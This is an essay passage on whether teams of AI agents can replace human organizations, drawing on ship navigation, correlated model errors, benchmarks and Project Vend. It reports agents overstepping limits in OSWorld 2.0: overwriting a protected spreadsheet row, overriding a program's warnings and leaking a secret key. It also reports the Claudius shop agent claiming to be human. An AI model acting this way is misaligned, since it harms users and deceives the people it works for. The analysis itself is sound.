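The collection later grew to 1,642 records from seven systems. One of these systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. According to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), 62.1 percent of ChatDev's runs contained some misalignment between agents. A typical run had 14 handoffs, in which one agent passes work to another.

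That paper uses the records to estimate how often a single handoff goes wrong. If each handoff fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in h handoffs is

1 − (1 − q)^h

Depending on which failures count, the estimates put q, the chance that a single handoff fails, at about 2 to 6 percent. Over 14 handoffs, the chance of at least one failure is 28 to 55 percent. Halving the number of handoffs would reduce it to 15 to 33 percent. The calculation assumes that handoffs fail independently, which isn't true of real ones, since a vague request at the start can confuse every later agent. But it shows why a chain of fairly reliable agents can be unreliable as a whole.

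Cemri and colleagues concluded that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026), because even capable people fail in a badly designed organization. This is close to the skeptics' argument, applied to a team with no people. But they based their conclusion on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, and newer models might ignore other agents less often. Proponents could also reply that a flawed organization of agents is software, which its developers can rewrite in an afternoon and run again.

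A newer collection suggests that there may not be many different flaws to fix. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs under 26 specific labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broader categories and about 80 percent of the specific labels. The remaining labels were rare, and finding nearly all of them took about 2,000 runs. So developers can learn the common ways teams fail from a small sample, but a company that depends on its agents would keep encountering unusual failures.

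Patel's remedy is for copies to share their internal activity directly instead of communicating in words. Kim, Gu and colleagues also mention this possibility and say it could change the overhead they measured. The teams in their study communicated in text, so the results are weak evidence about a firm whose copies don't. In a footnote, Patel questions the idea himself, because having to put something into a few words can force the speaker to work out what matters.

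### What people did in the Virtual Lab

*The Virtual Lab* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known attempt to fill the posts of a research group with agents. The researchers used the agents to design nanobodies for newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that can attach to a virus. One agent acted as principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, and directed other agents in roles such as immunologist, computer scientist and critic. The agents discussed the research plan in team meetings, and single agents carried out particular tasks in individual meetings.

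The agents decided to start from four known nanobodies and look for mutations that would improve them. They combined three existing programs, one to score possible mutations, one to predict the shape of the nanobody attached to the virus, and one to refine that prediction. A weighted score then ranked the candidates. The process took a few days and produced 92 designs. A later commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, reports that a modified version of one nanobody attached to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a modified version of another attached to JN.1, which the originals had not done.

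The commentary's conclusion that such teams can autonomously generate and validate working molecules is nearly right about generation, but people did the validation. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*, the designs went to the laboratory of John Pak, one of the project's senior scientists, for testing. A person had also set up the lead agent and watched over the meetings. Stanford University (2025) explains that the work began with a problem from the researchers.

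By one count, the people wrote about 1,600 words during the project and the agents about 122,000. Word counts are a poor measure of who contributed what, because choosing the question takes one sentence and the laboratory work of making and testing 92 proteins isn't counted at all. The success of two designs also doesn't show how much the division into roles helped, since the three programs from outside the team did much of the technical work.

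### Performing a role and holding it

The agent that led the Virtual Lab had the title of principal investigator and did some of the job, setting agendas and drawing conclusions from what the others said. A human principal investigator also decides whether a project deserves the laboratory's money, answers for the published results, and still has the job when the project ends, so colleagues know whom to ask if a result fails to hold up a year later. The agent had no such position among the scientists.

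Developers can supply some of what is missing. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each part of a system separately isn't enough, because failures can arise from the way working parts interact, so someone who can act on the consequences has to learn of them. Developers could give an agent that records bearings a memory that lasts from one voyage to the next, permission to demand a new sighting, and a way to stop the work. The other agents would then have to respond to it, so for them it would hold the position of recorder instead of only copying numbers into a log.

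Many roles also involve acting for someone in particular. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that serve different people and have private information. It finds that some failures change meaning in this setting, because an act can be loyal to one person and fail another. An agent on a research team does its job badly if it withholds a useful fact, but an attorney does the job badly by handing the client's private papers to the other side, even if that speeds up the case.

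This makes the courtroom a harder example than Evans and colleagues suggest. Its roles are well defined, but they are defined partly by how the people or models filling them relate to each other. Suppose copies of one model, each with its own instructions, served as the judge and both attorneys. Each might argue or rule as well as a good lawyer would. The client who lost could still ask whether three copies with the same training had missed the same point, and whether the company that runs them had an interest in the outcome. A better model wouldn't settle the second question, because it is about who controls the copies. Patel's automated firm can ignore that question internally as long as all the copies work for the same owner, but the customers, shareholders and courts it deals with would still want to know whom its agents were acting for.

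## Whether copies of one model can check one another

If a judge and two attorneys are copies of one model, all three may miss the same point. The same danger exists wherever some members of an organization check the work of others, and many institutional roles exist mainly to catch errors made in other roles. For example, auditors go over a bookkeeper's accounts, pharmacists read a doctor's prescription before filling it, and programmers review each other's code.

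On the *Palau*, sailors did most of their checking as part of another job. Plotters had usually taken bearings themselves, so they could recognize a bad one. In his review of *Cognition in the Wild*, Bazerman adds that senior sailors' broader understanding let them monitor the juniors and support the whole team's work. Hutchins compares the team members to a "flexible connective tissue" that keeps information moving when something disrupts the work.

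Copies of a model would share even more knowledge than the sailors did, because each would know everything the others had learned in training. But the plotter also had separate eyes and was looking at a chart, so glare that made a sailor misread the alidade didn't affect the plotter. If a copy makes a mistake because of a gap in its training, the copy that checks its work has the same gap.

### Groups that agree too soon

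Patel expects his copies to communicate almost perfectly, and he counts this as an advantage. Hutchins used computer simulations to study how communication affects a group, first in *The social organization of distributed cognition* (1991) and again in a chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*.

Each simulated mind is a small connectionist network, a set of simple units joined by links. Each unit stands for a possible belief about the situation, and its activation is the strength of that belief. Compatible beliefs strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until the network settles on one interpretation. Even a single network has a confirmation bias, because once one interpretation is stronger than the others, it weakens the beliefs that count against it.

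*The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, a 2020 blog post, reproduces passages from Hutchins's chapter. The networks could differ in their starting beliefs, the links between their beliefs and the evidence they received. Without communication, these differences led them to different interpretations. Hutchins then let the networks influence each other and made them more persuasive with each run. The more persuasive they were, the faster groups of them settled on one interpretation, and after that they hardly responded to new evidence.

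Hutchins concludes that a "megamind" of the kind Isaac Asimov imagined would have a worse confirmation bias than any individual. He is less sure that people ever communicate richly enough to develop this bias, but he cites a 1982 experiment in which witnesses to a crime described the suspect together. Their descriptions were more complete than those of individual witnesses but contained significantly more invented details.

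Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, ran a similar simulation that makes the process easier to follow. Four networks had to classify an animal as a cat or a bird. The evidence, split among them, added up to 1.7 for the cat's features and 0.7 for the bird's. But every network started with an activation of 0.5 for the belief that the animal was a bird.

When the four networks didn't communicate, two settled on the cat, one couldn't decide, and the fourth, which had evidence only of feathers, chose the bird. The results were similar when they exchanged beliefs every fourth round. When they exchanged them every round, all four quickly settled on the bird.

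Each link passed on half of the sender's activation. If the networks communicated before their beliefs had changed, each would receive 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in favor of "bird" from the other three. The first network would receive only 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.4 in favor of fur, the best-supported feature. To each network, the other three would therefore appear to confirm an expectation that none of the four had checked.

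That explanation is incomplete. In another version, the networks shared only their beliefs about the animal's features. Constant communication still led all four to favor the bird, though three favored it less strongly than when they shared only verdicts. Smart and Shadbolt suggest that the networks gave extra weight to reports that fitted what they already expected.

Copies of a model also share expectations before they see any evidence. Copies that exchanged their internal activity directly, as Patel imagines, would resemble these networks more than copies that exchange written reports do. But unlike the networks, a language model may be able to ask other copies whether they saw a bird or only expected one.

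Too much trust between agents can have a similar effect, because it lets one agent's error spread through the group. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes simulations by Glinton and colleagues in which a few agents read an unreliable sensor and the rest depend on their neighbors. When an agent becomes sure enough of a claim, it changes its mind and tells its own neighbors. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and an agent considers a claim 60 percent likely. If it thinks a neighbor is right 60 percent of the time, hearing the neighbor agree raises its estimate to 69 percent. If it thinks the neighbor is right 90 percent of the time, its estimate rises to 93 percent and it passes the claim on, even if the claim came from a wrong sensor reading. Errors spread less in hierarchical networks, which gives some support to having agents report to a coordinator.

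Other simulations are more favorable to communication. In *A Model of Collective Interpretation* (Gavetti and Warglien, 2015), groups interpret a situation better as members pay more attention to each other, up to a point where conformity makes them worse. Groups are most vulnerable to this in ambiguous situations, while novel ones require more attention to others. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reexamined earlier models by Kevin Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld in which researchers did better with fewer connections, and found that the result didn't hold up when the models' parameters were changed. In simulations by Angere and Olsson (2016), more connections could even help if members shared only what they considered highly certain and didn't repeat information without new support.

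The simulations show why a copy shouldn't count another copy's agreement as new evidence when both started with the same expectation, but they don't show that copies should communicate less in general.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a checker misses a fraction q of the errors in the work it reads. Two independent checkers both miss q² of them, so if each misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both. If their misses are correlated, the fraction is

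q² + r·q(1 − q)

If two checkers each miss a share q of errors, the share that both miss is q² + rq(1 − q), where r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if one checker's misses don't help to predict the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The second term is the covariance, the amount by which joint misses exceed what chance would produce. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 55 out of 1,000 errors get through, compared with 10 if the misses were independent.

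| Correlation r | Each misses 10% | Each misses 5% | Each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 1.44% | 0.53% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.63% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Proponents can fairly answer that a good enough model can make up for a lack of independence. In the table, two copies that each miss 2 percent of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, do about as well as two independent checkers that each miss 10 percent.

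Adding copies of one model catches fewer errors than adding equally accurate independent checkers. Suppose every copy misses the same 5 percent of errors, and each also misses about 5 percent of the rest at random. Each copy then misses about 10 percent in total. Two copies together miss a little over 5 percent, and a thousand still miss 5 percent. Three independent checkers that each miss 10 percent would together miss only 0.1 percent.

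### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rates were 42 percent for the models and about 13 percent for random choices.

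These percentages aren't values of r, because they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. They matter when an organization gives two models the same job and compares the results. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 5.5 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those. The organization would accept a wrong answer in 3.3 percent of all cases because the models agreed. In the other 2.2 percent, the models would disagree, and the organization would know that at least one of them was wrong.

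More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of the most accurate models' "errors" may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong. But the pattern also appeared when 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions and the researchers compared those ratings with their own.

The researchers also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they shared, and some judges especially overrated models from their own company. An exact copy that always gave the same answers would therefore give the original a score of 100 percent. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. If an organization had its old model check the new one this way, the old model would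 reject some of the new one's best work.

All of these models date from before mid-2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern has continued, their remaining mistakes are more alike.

According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, a study by Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar to each other than people's are. This is a reason to be careful about replacing several human reviewers with several models, although the study didn't measure error-checking.

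### Making a second check independent

Developers could try to make copies differ by giving them different prompts, such as by telling one to act as a skeptic. A prompt can change two of the three things that differed in Hutchins's simulations, the evidence and the starting point. The third, the links between beliefs, corresponds roughly to a model's weights, which copies share.

But the experimental evidence on prompts is discouraging. A 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that code written by one model varies less than the code it learned from. Changing the prompt or making the output more random didn't solve this. The study measured variety, though, and a skeptical prompt might still help by making a copy check more carefully.

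Using a model from another family helps somewhat more. On the larger leaderboard, the researchers' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, give the same wrong answer roughly 40 percent of the time when both are wrong. If they share a company and architecture, the figure is about 54 percent. Chance alone would give 13 percent, so changing both company and architecture removes only about a third of the agreement above chance. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

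A checker can also use different data or tools. The three bearings on the *Palau* came from three landmarks, and the depth of the water came from another instrument. Seifert and Hutchins found that such teams caught almost all their errors. This is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, though the sailors also differed from each other in ways that copies wouldn't. In an office, a copy that compares an invoice with the warehouse's delivery records can find a mistake that rereading the invoice wouldn't reveal, but both copies might still misunderstand the records in the same way.

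Delaying communication is easy, since each copy only has to finish its own check before it sees another's verdict. In Smart and Shadbolt's simulation, networks that communicated only in rounds 1 to 5 of 30 all soon favored the bird. When they communicated only in rounds 16 to 20, they ended up close to where they would have been with no communication. The delay preserved the two correct verdicts, but the network that had seen only feathers also kept its wrong one, so somebody would still have to weigh the copies' reports.

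A developer can restart a copy from a point before it saw another reviewer's opinion, which is impossible with a human reviewer. But keeping copies from seeing each other's opinions doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared training. The models on the leaderboards answered separately and still often chose the same wrong answers.

The remaining remedy is a formal test, which gives a result without relying on any checker's judgment. A program can verify each step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, or add up a company's payments and compare the total with the bank's. The leaderboard research shows the value of an outside standard, because researchers could tell that the judges' grades were too generous only by comparing them with answer keys. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate each combination of judge and model.

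An organization could do something similar by planting errors in work that two copies are about to check and counting how many get past both. It could then estimate r for its own work, and because the copies are software, it could run thousands of trials. But the planted errors would include only the kinds that somebody thought of.

Formal tests have the same limitation. Suppose a customer asks for a billing program that taxes goods but not delivery, and one copy misreads the request and writes a program that taxes both. If a second copy writes the test and misreads the request in the same way, the program will pass. No one will notice the error until someone who knows what the customer meant looks at a bill.

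## Instruments and records that have become software

A program can compare a company's payments with the bank's total only because both are already data. Much of what institutions work with is now in that form. Banks keep balances in databases, engineers keep drawings in design files, and a software company's product is text. Proponents of an intelligence explosion see this as a head start for AI, because people have spent decades converting their instruments and records into a form that programs can use directly.

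### What makes software easy to take over

A database holds its state (everything it currently records) as named, typed values. A program can retrieve one supplier's unpaid invoices, change one of them, and check that the totals still agree. The database can also enforce rules, such as rejecting any payment that doesn't refer to an invoice. Source code is even more convenient, because a programmer or an agent can copy a whole project, change the copy, run the tests, and delete the copy if they fail, which isn't possible with a physical setting such as a harbor.

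*Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) applies Hutchins's theory to computer interfaces. It defines an interface as the boundary between two media, where information changes form as it crosses. By that definition, a bearing on the *Palau* crossed several interfaces between the landmark and the chart. Each crossing required a person's attention and created a chance for human error.

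If the sensor, the log and the chart are all software, the number can pass between them without anyone repeating or copying it. But getting the number in the first place still involves measuring a physical landmark.

### One tool call from request to result

Suppose an agent has to enter a hotel bill of 412 euros in a company's expense system. The harness has given the model a description of each tool it may use, including one that adds an expense. That tool's description lists the required inputs: the expense report number, the date, the amount, the currency and an account code from a fixed list.

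The model can only produce text, so it writes a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the fields. The harness recognizes the request and checks that no field is missing and that this agent has permission to add expenses. Then it passes the request to the expense system, which applies its own rules. If the account code doesn't exist, the system returns an error naming the faulty field, and the model can correct the request. Otherwise the system stores the expense and returns the report's new total. The harness adds this result to the text the model is reading, and the model chooses its next action.

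The result confirms that the system stored 412 euros. It doesn't confirm that the hotel charged 412 euros, or that anybody stayed there.

This works well when a developer has documented the interface and keeps it stable. The Model Context Protocol is a standard that lets developers describe tools to different models in the same way. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents use such tools alongside ordinary screens.

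A lot of office software has no such interface for agents, so they have to use the screen made for people. The agent receives a screenshot, locates the right field, and sends a click to its coordinates. Then it types the amount and takes another screenshot to check the result. If the click lands in the wrong box, no error message names the faulty field. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an early smartphone agent that could identify the right button and still miss it slightly.

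Newer models are better at locating items on a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model at the time scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots of professional software, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9 percent. But screens can change while a model is thinking. In one simulated hotel booking, an advertisement drifted across the page, and the agent located its close button correctly, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

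### Long tasks on a simulated desktop

The hotel booking comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in June 2026. Its predecessor had become too easy, with the best agents completing over 80 percent of its tasks, which take a person about two minutes each. The new version has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to submit a travel claim. It reads the company's reimbursement rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to charges at a bank, and copies the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another AI model. At the end, a program checks the files and accounts against a list of checkpoints, with an average of about 27 per task.

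Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June, completing 20.6 percent of the tasks in full. Its attempts cost about $72 each on average, or roughly $350 per completed task. None of the models the researchers plotted by task length finished a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

Yuan and colleagues say that agents often kept following old rules after they had changed, and that clicking and coding were rarely the problem. In a purchase-order task, a new chat message replaced an earlier instruction while the agent was reading something else, and a later message changed the budget again. Agents also submitted forms without checking them and spent less than 7 percent of their effort detecting and repairing their own errors.

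The purchase-order task also shows a risk of bypassing the screen. GPT-5.5, which spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7, which used the screen about as much as it used code, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. The researchers ran each model only once per task and warn against reading too much into such contrasts. But a direct edit to a file can skip the checks that the application, or a documented interface, would have made.

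In about a third of the 216 runs by these two models, the agent bypassed the visible interface. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, and another published a project with a secret access key still in it. Proponents could still count some of the bypassing as ingenuity, since an agent doesn't need buttons designed for people. Later models may be more careful. On OpenAI's own test of unsafe computer use, where lower scores are better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 percent, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

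The benchmark is easier than office work in some respects. Live websites change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't be reset after each attempt, so the researchers built 31 imitations. Trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and online discussions. Their tasks probably depend less on unwritten practices than the work of a real accounts department does.

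### Why later scores don't compare

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains the two ways of scoring the test. Full completion is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes, with some checkpoints counting more than others. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent had an independent 95 percent chance of passing each one, its partial score would be 95 percent, but it would complete only a quarter of the tasks.

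Claude Opus 4.8's partial score in June was 54.8 percent. It got full marks on 20.6 percent of tasks, so it must have averaged about 43 percent on the rest. Two agents can have nearly the same partial score but complete different shares of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 percent and completed 13 percent of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8, limited to one action at a time, scored 49.3 percent and completed 18.5 percent.

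Companies usually advertise the partial score, and they measure it in different ways. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* collects the published results with notes on each. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *OSWorld 2.0*. The table combines figures from both, as of late November 2026, with the original result.

| Model and source | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
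|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | A second entry with the same settings has 31.4% and 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with tasks and grading that Anthropic modified |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, with Meta's own harness |
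| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% | August release, only the tasks that work offline |

So GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 percent doesn't show that it is worse than Claude Fable 5.1, or that it would finish 72.6 percent of the work. The choice of grader can also affect a score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that combines screen actions with typed commands. The same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, ran the agent, simulated the user and did the grading that required a model's judgment. That grading makes up only about 12 percent of the score on average, but the grader would share the agent's blind spots.

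The two entries for Claude Opus 5 are the most puzzling, because Snorkel AI doesn't explain why they differ by 13 points. The lower score is one and a half times the best result in June, and the higher one is more than double it. Agents are improving fast at this kind of work, but by either score, they still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

Ship navigation can show what happens to an institution years after software takes over its instruments, because the change there is largely complete. A benchmark can't show this either.

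### How satellites replaced the bearing taker

A satellite receiver finds its position from distances. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and what time it is, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. A clock error of one millionth of a second would add 300 meters to every distance, so the receiver has to work out b as well as the three coordinates of x. That takes four satellites. A fifth does what the third bearing did on the *Palau*: if the five distances don't fit any single position, at least one of them is wrong.

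An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) then shows the ship on a digital chart and continuously updates its position. International rules phased in the system between 2012 and 2018. The receiver and display replace the work of the bearing takers and plotter, without a hoey or a telephone line. The officer on watch always has a current fix instead of getting one every three minutes. The system can also compare a planned route with the depths on the chart and sound an alarm if the ship approaches shallow water.

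After a series of groundings of ships that navigated mainly by ECDIS, the electronic chart system, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) and its Danish counterpart (DMAIB) studied how crews use it. They interviewed 155 users and gathered observations on 31 ships in 2018, according to MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*. Their full report, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, came out in 2021.

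Interviewees regarded the continuous position as the greatest benefit. Some said they had more time to look out of the window because they no longer had to keep walking to the chart table. Software without AI absorbed most of a team's calculation and did it faster and more accurately, which supports the proponents' argument.

### Alarms that nobody hears

An officer enters a safety depth into the ship's electronic chart system (ECDIS), based on how much water the ship needs. The system picks a line of equal depth on the chart, called the safety contour, and treats everything on its shallow side as dangerous. If the chart has no line at the safety depth, the system uses the next deeper one.

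Suppose a ship needs 12 meters of water and the chart has depth lines at 5, 10, 20 and 30 meters. The safety contour will be the 20-meter line, so the alarm will sound whenever the ship approaches water between 12 and 20 meters deep, even though it could cross that water safely. According to DMAIB, people planning voyages mentioned this difficulty more often than any other.

Crews responded by switching alarms off or silencing them without looking. In an insurer's survey that the investigators quote, 45 percent of all respondents and 60 percent of third officers agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating. In a harbor, with a pilot on board and everyone watching the water, this may do little harm. The investigators worried more about an officer alone at night near a coast, when alarms are rarer and more likely to matter.

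The tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait one night in September 2013. British investigators found that a junior officer had planned a route straight across the bank, although it was marked on the chart, and that the captain hadn't checked the route. The ship's electronic chart system (ECDIS) could check routes automatically, but nobody used that feature properly, and the system's alarm made no sound. The officer on watch took 19 minutes to realize that the ship was aground.

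Three years later the bulk carrier *Muros* grounded on a sandbank off the English coast, also while following the plan on its ECDIS, according to ShipAxis' *Usage of ECDIS* (2017). After an accident involving the *Molly Manx*, New Zealand's investigators wrote that ECDIS becomes ineffective if its settings are wrong. Some problems are found without an accident. *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin issue 14*, from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, links 23 of 502 ship detentions to officers unfamiliar with the system.

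Accident reports can't show whether electronic chart systems (ECDIS) made shipping safer or more dangerous overall, because they leave out the ships that avoided running aground. *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, found that most thought ECDIS improved safety, though they also reported system crashes and inconsistent use of the safety contour. The accidents are better evidence of what work remained after the plotter's job disappeared. Someone still had to enter the right settings, check the plan and respond to warnings.

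### When the chart is wrong

In January 2013 the US Navy minesweeper *Guardian* ran aground on Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines. The digital chart its crew relied on showed the reef about eight nautical miles from its true position. Another chart showed the reef in the right place, and the Navy's investigation blamed the crew for failing to resolve the difference.

A fifth satellite can reveal an error in a ship's position, but it wouldn't have helped the *Guardian*, because the position was correct and the chart showed the reef in the wrong place. On the *Palau*, a landmark charted in the wrong place would have produced a large triangle, just as a bad bearing did. The old method tested the ship's position and the chart together, although nobody had designed it mainly for that, and satellite positioning removed this test along with the labor.

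International training rules therefore still require officers to check the ship's position by an independent method. They can take bearings, or lay the radar picture over the chart and see whether the coastlines match. DMAIB found that many officers saw little point in these checks because they rarely revealed a discrepancy. Only officers who had experienced a chart error or an unannounced loss of satellite signals fully appreciated the checks. One inspection record from 2018 describes a voyage from Basra to Fujairah during which the crew never checked the ship's satellite position.

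The new equipment also made the old check harder. Drawing a bearing on an ECDIS with a trackball takes more effort than drawing it on paper, and one captain called it "a bit of a headache". The radar overlay is quicker, but some port inspectors didn't accept it and wanted to see positions an officer had entered by hand.

When an ECDIS broke down, most crews relied on technicians ashore to repair or adjust it. Few officers had been trained to diagnose faults, and many captains didn't want to disconnect working equipment for practice. The ship no longer needed a plotter, but it now depended on satellite operators, chart producers and a software company's support staff. By the test proposed for the gyrocompass, the function had moved to other people, and no machine had fully absorbed it.

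### Who is responsible for a ship without a crew

A ship that steers itself would remove the officer on watch too. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for such vessels, the MASS Code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, the code covers remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, which are expected to be as safe as conventional ones. It took effect on July 1, 2026, but isn't mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032.

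The IMO's code for autonomous ships still requires a captain but allows the captain to work from shore. The captain retains overall responsibility at all times, according to *New international framework to regulate MASS* by IFSMA, the international federation of ship captains' associations. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* adds that the crew members who manage the ship, on board or remotely, must be able to interpret the system's reports, verify its decisions and override them.

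Experience with ECDIS suggests that this will be difficult. A person who has to verify a system's decisions needs to understand the system and keep paying attention to it. Many officers did neither, even aboard ships they could see out of. A captain ashore would depend on sensors and a data link for everything.

The code also does not settle who pays or goes to prison after a collision. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal analysis from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, distinguishes this legal liability from the master's responsibility for running the ship, and notes that the code leaves open to whom the law should attribute the software's actions. For now, an AI could do all of a captain's work on a cargo ship without having a captain's standing.

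### Keeping the record true

In navigation, software has taken over almost all of the instruments' calculations. Much of the remaining work is keeping the record matched to the world, such as checking whether the reef is where the chart shows it and whether the safety depth suits this ship with today's cargo. Office agents also rely on a record that no longer matches the world when they go on spending a budget that a colleague has just cut, even if their arithmetic is perfect.

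Proponents can answer that machines can do the matching too. DMAIB itself recommends this for positions, and expects that an ECDIS could verify the ship's position automatically by comparing several satellite systems with each other and with radio stations on land. A program could also compare the radar picture with the chart every second, which no officer would do. An error of eight nautical miles should stand out if the radar can detect the reef or something on it.

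Smaller errors are harder because no two measurements agree exactly. Suppose the satellite position is typically off by 5 meters and the radar position by 50, again with invented figures. The difference between them will then have a typical size of

√(5² + 50²) ≈ 50 meters

If the program sounds an alarm when the difference exceeds three times this amount, or 150 meters, normal errors will trigger it in about 0.27 percent of comparisons. With a new comparison every second, that is roughly ten false alarms an hour. Raising the limit to 250 meters reduces false alarms to about one every three weeks, but the program will then usually miss an error of 200 meters.

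An AI should have an advantage over a bored third officer because it can investigate the ten-thousandth alarm as thoroughly as the first. It could check the depth, the camera and a second chart each time. But an AI can still neglect problems even though it doesn't get tired. The agents tested in June 2026 ignored incoming messages and left errors uncorrected after noticing them.

The proponents' answer is strongest where the record is itself the thing that matters. Source code is the program itself rather than a description of it, so a test that runs the code examines the program directly. An AI that works on software can therefore check most of its own changes on a computer, without anyone having to measure anything in the outside world, although the tests may still miss what the customer wanted.

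It also holds for physical facts that a separate sensor can read often enough and early enough to act on, such as a ship's position relative to a visible coast. The depth of the water ahead usually isn't one of these, because an ordinary echo sounder measures the depth under the ship, and by the time it shows that the water is two meters too shallow, the ship may be unable to stop. The hotel bill is a different case, because an agent can compare the receipt with the bank's record, but both would look the same if the employee had taken a friend along at the company's expense.

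Somebody has to survey the seabed before it can be charted, and survey it again where sandbanks move. An uncrewed vessel with sonar could do much of that work and send its data directly to the people or programs that update the charts. It would still need a port, repairs, permission to enter the waters it surveys, and a chart authority willing to publish the depths it measures.

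## What AI-run businesses and projects still need from outside

Agents' dependence on outsiders such as a chart authority is easiest to see when they try to do a whole job that combines procedures, roles and software. In an early attempt in 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software firm called TheAgentCompany. The best agent at first completed 24 percent of the 175 tasks. The agent's colleagues were also simulated, and nobody lost money when it failed. Since then, developers and researchers have given agents a real shop to run, freelance projects that clients had paid for, and open research questions.

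### A shop in the office lunchroom

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). Willison's note on the experiment, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes instructions to make a profit and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things, especially tungsten cubes, for far too little. For a while it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

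The follow-up post, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had two AI colleagues: Seymour Cash, the chief executive, who set targets, and Clothius, who designed custom clothing and other merchandise. People still had to approve purchases because Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves, work that an ordinary shop would have to pay for.

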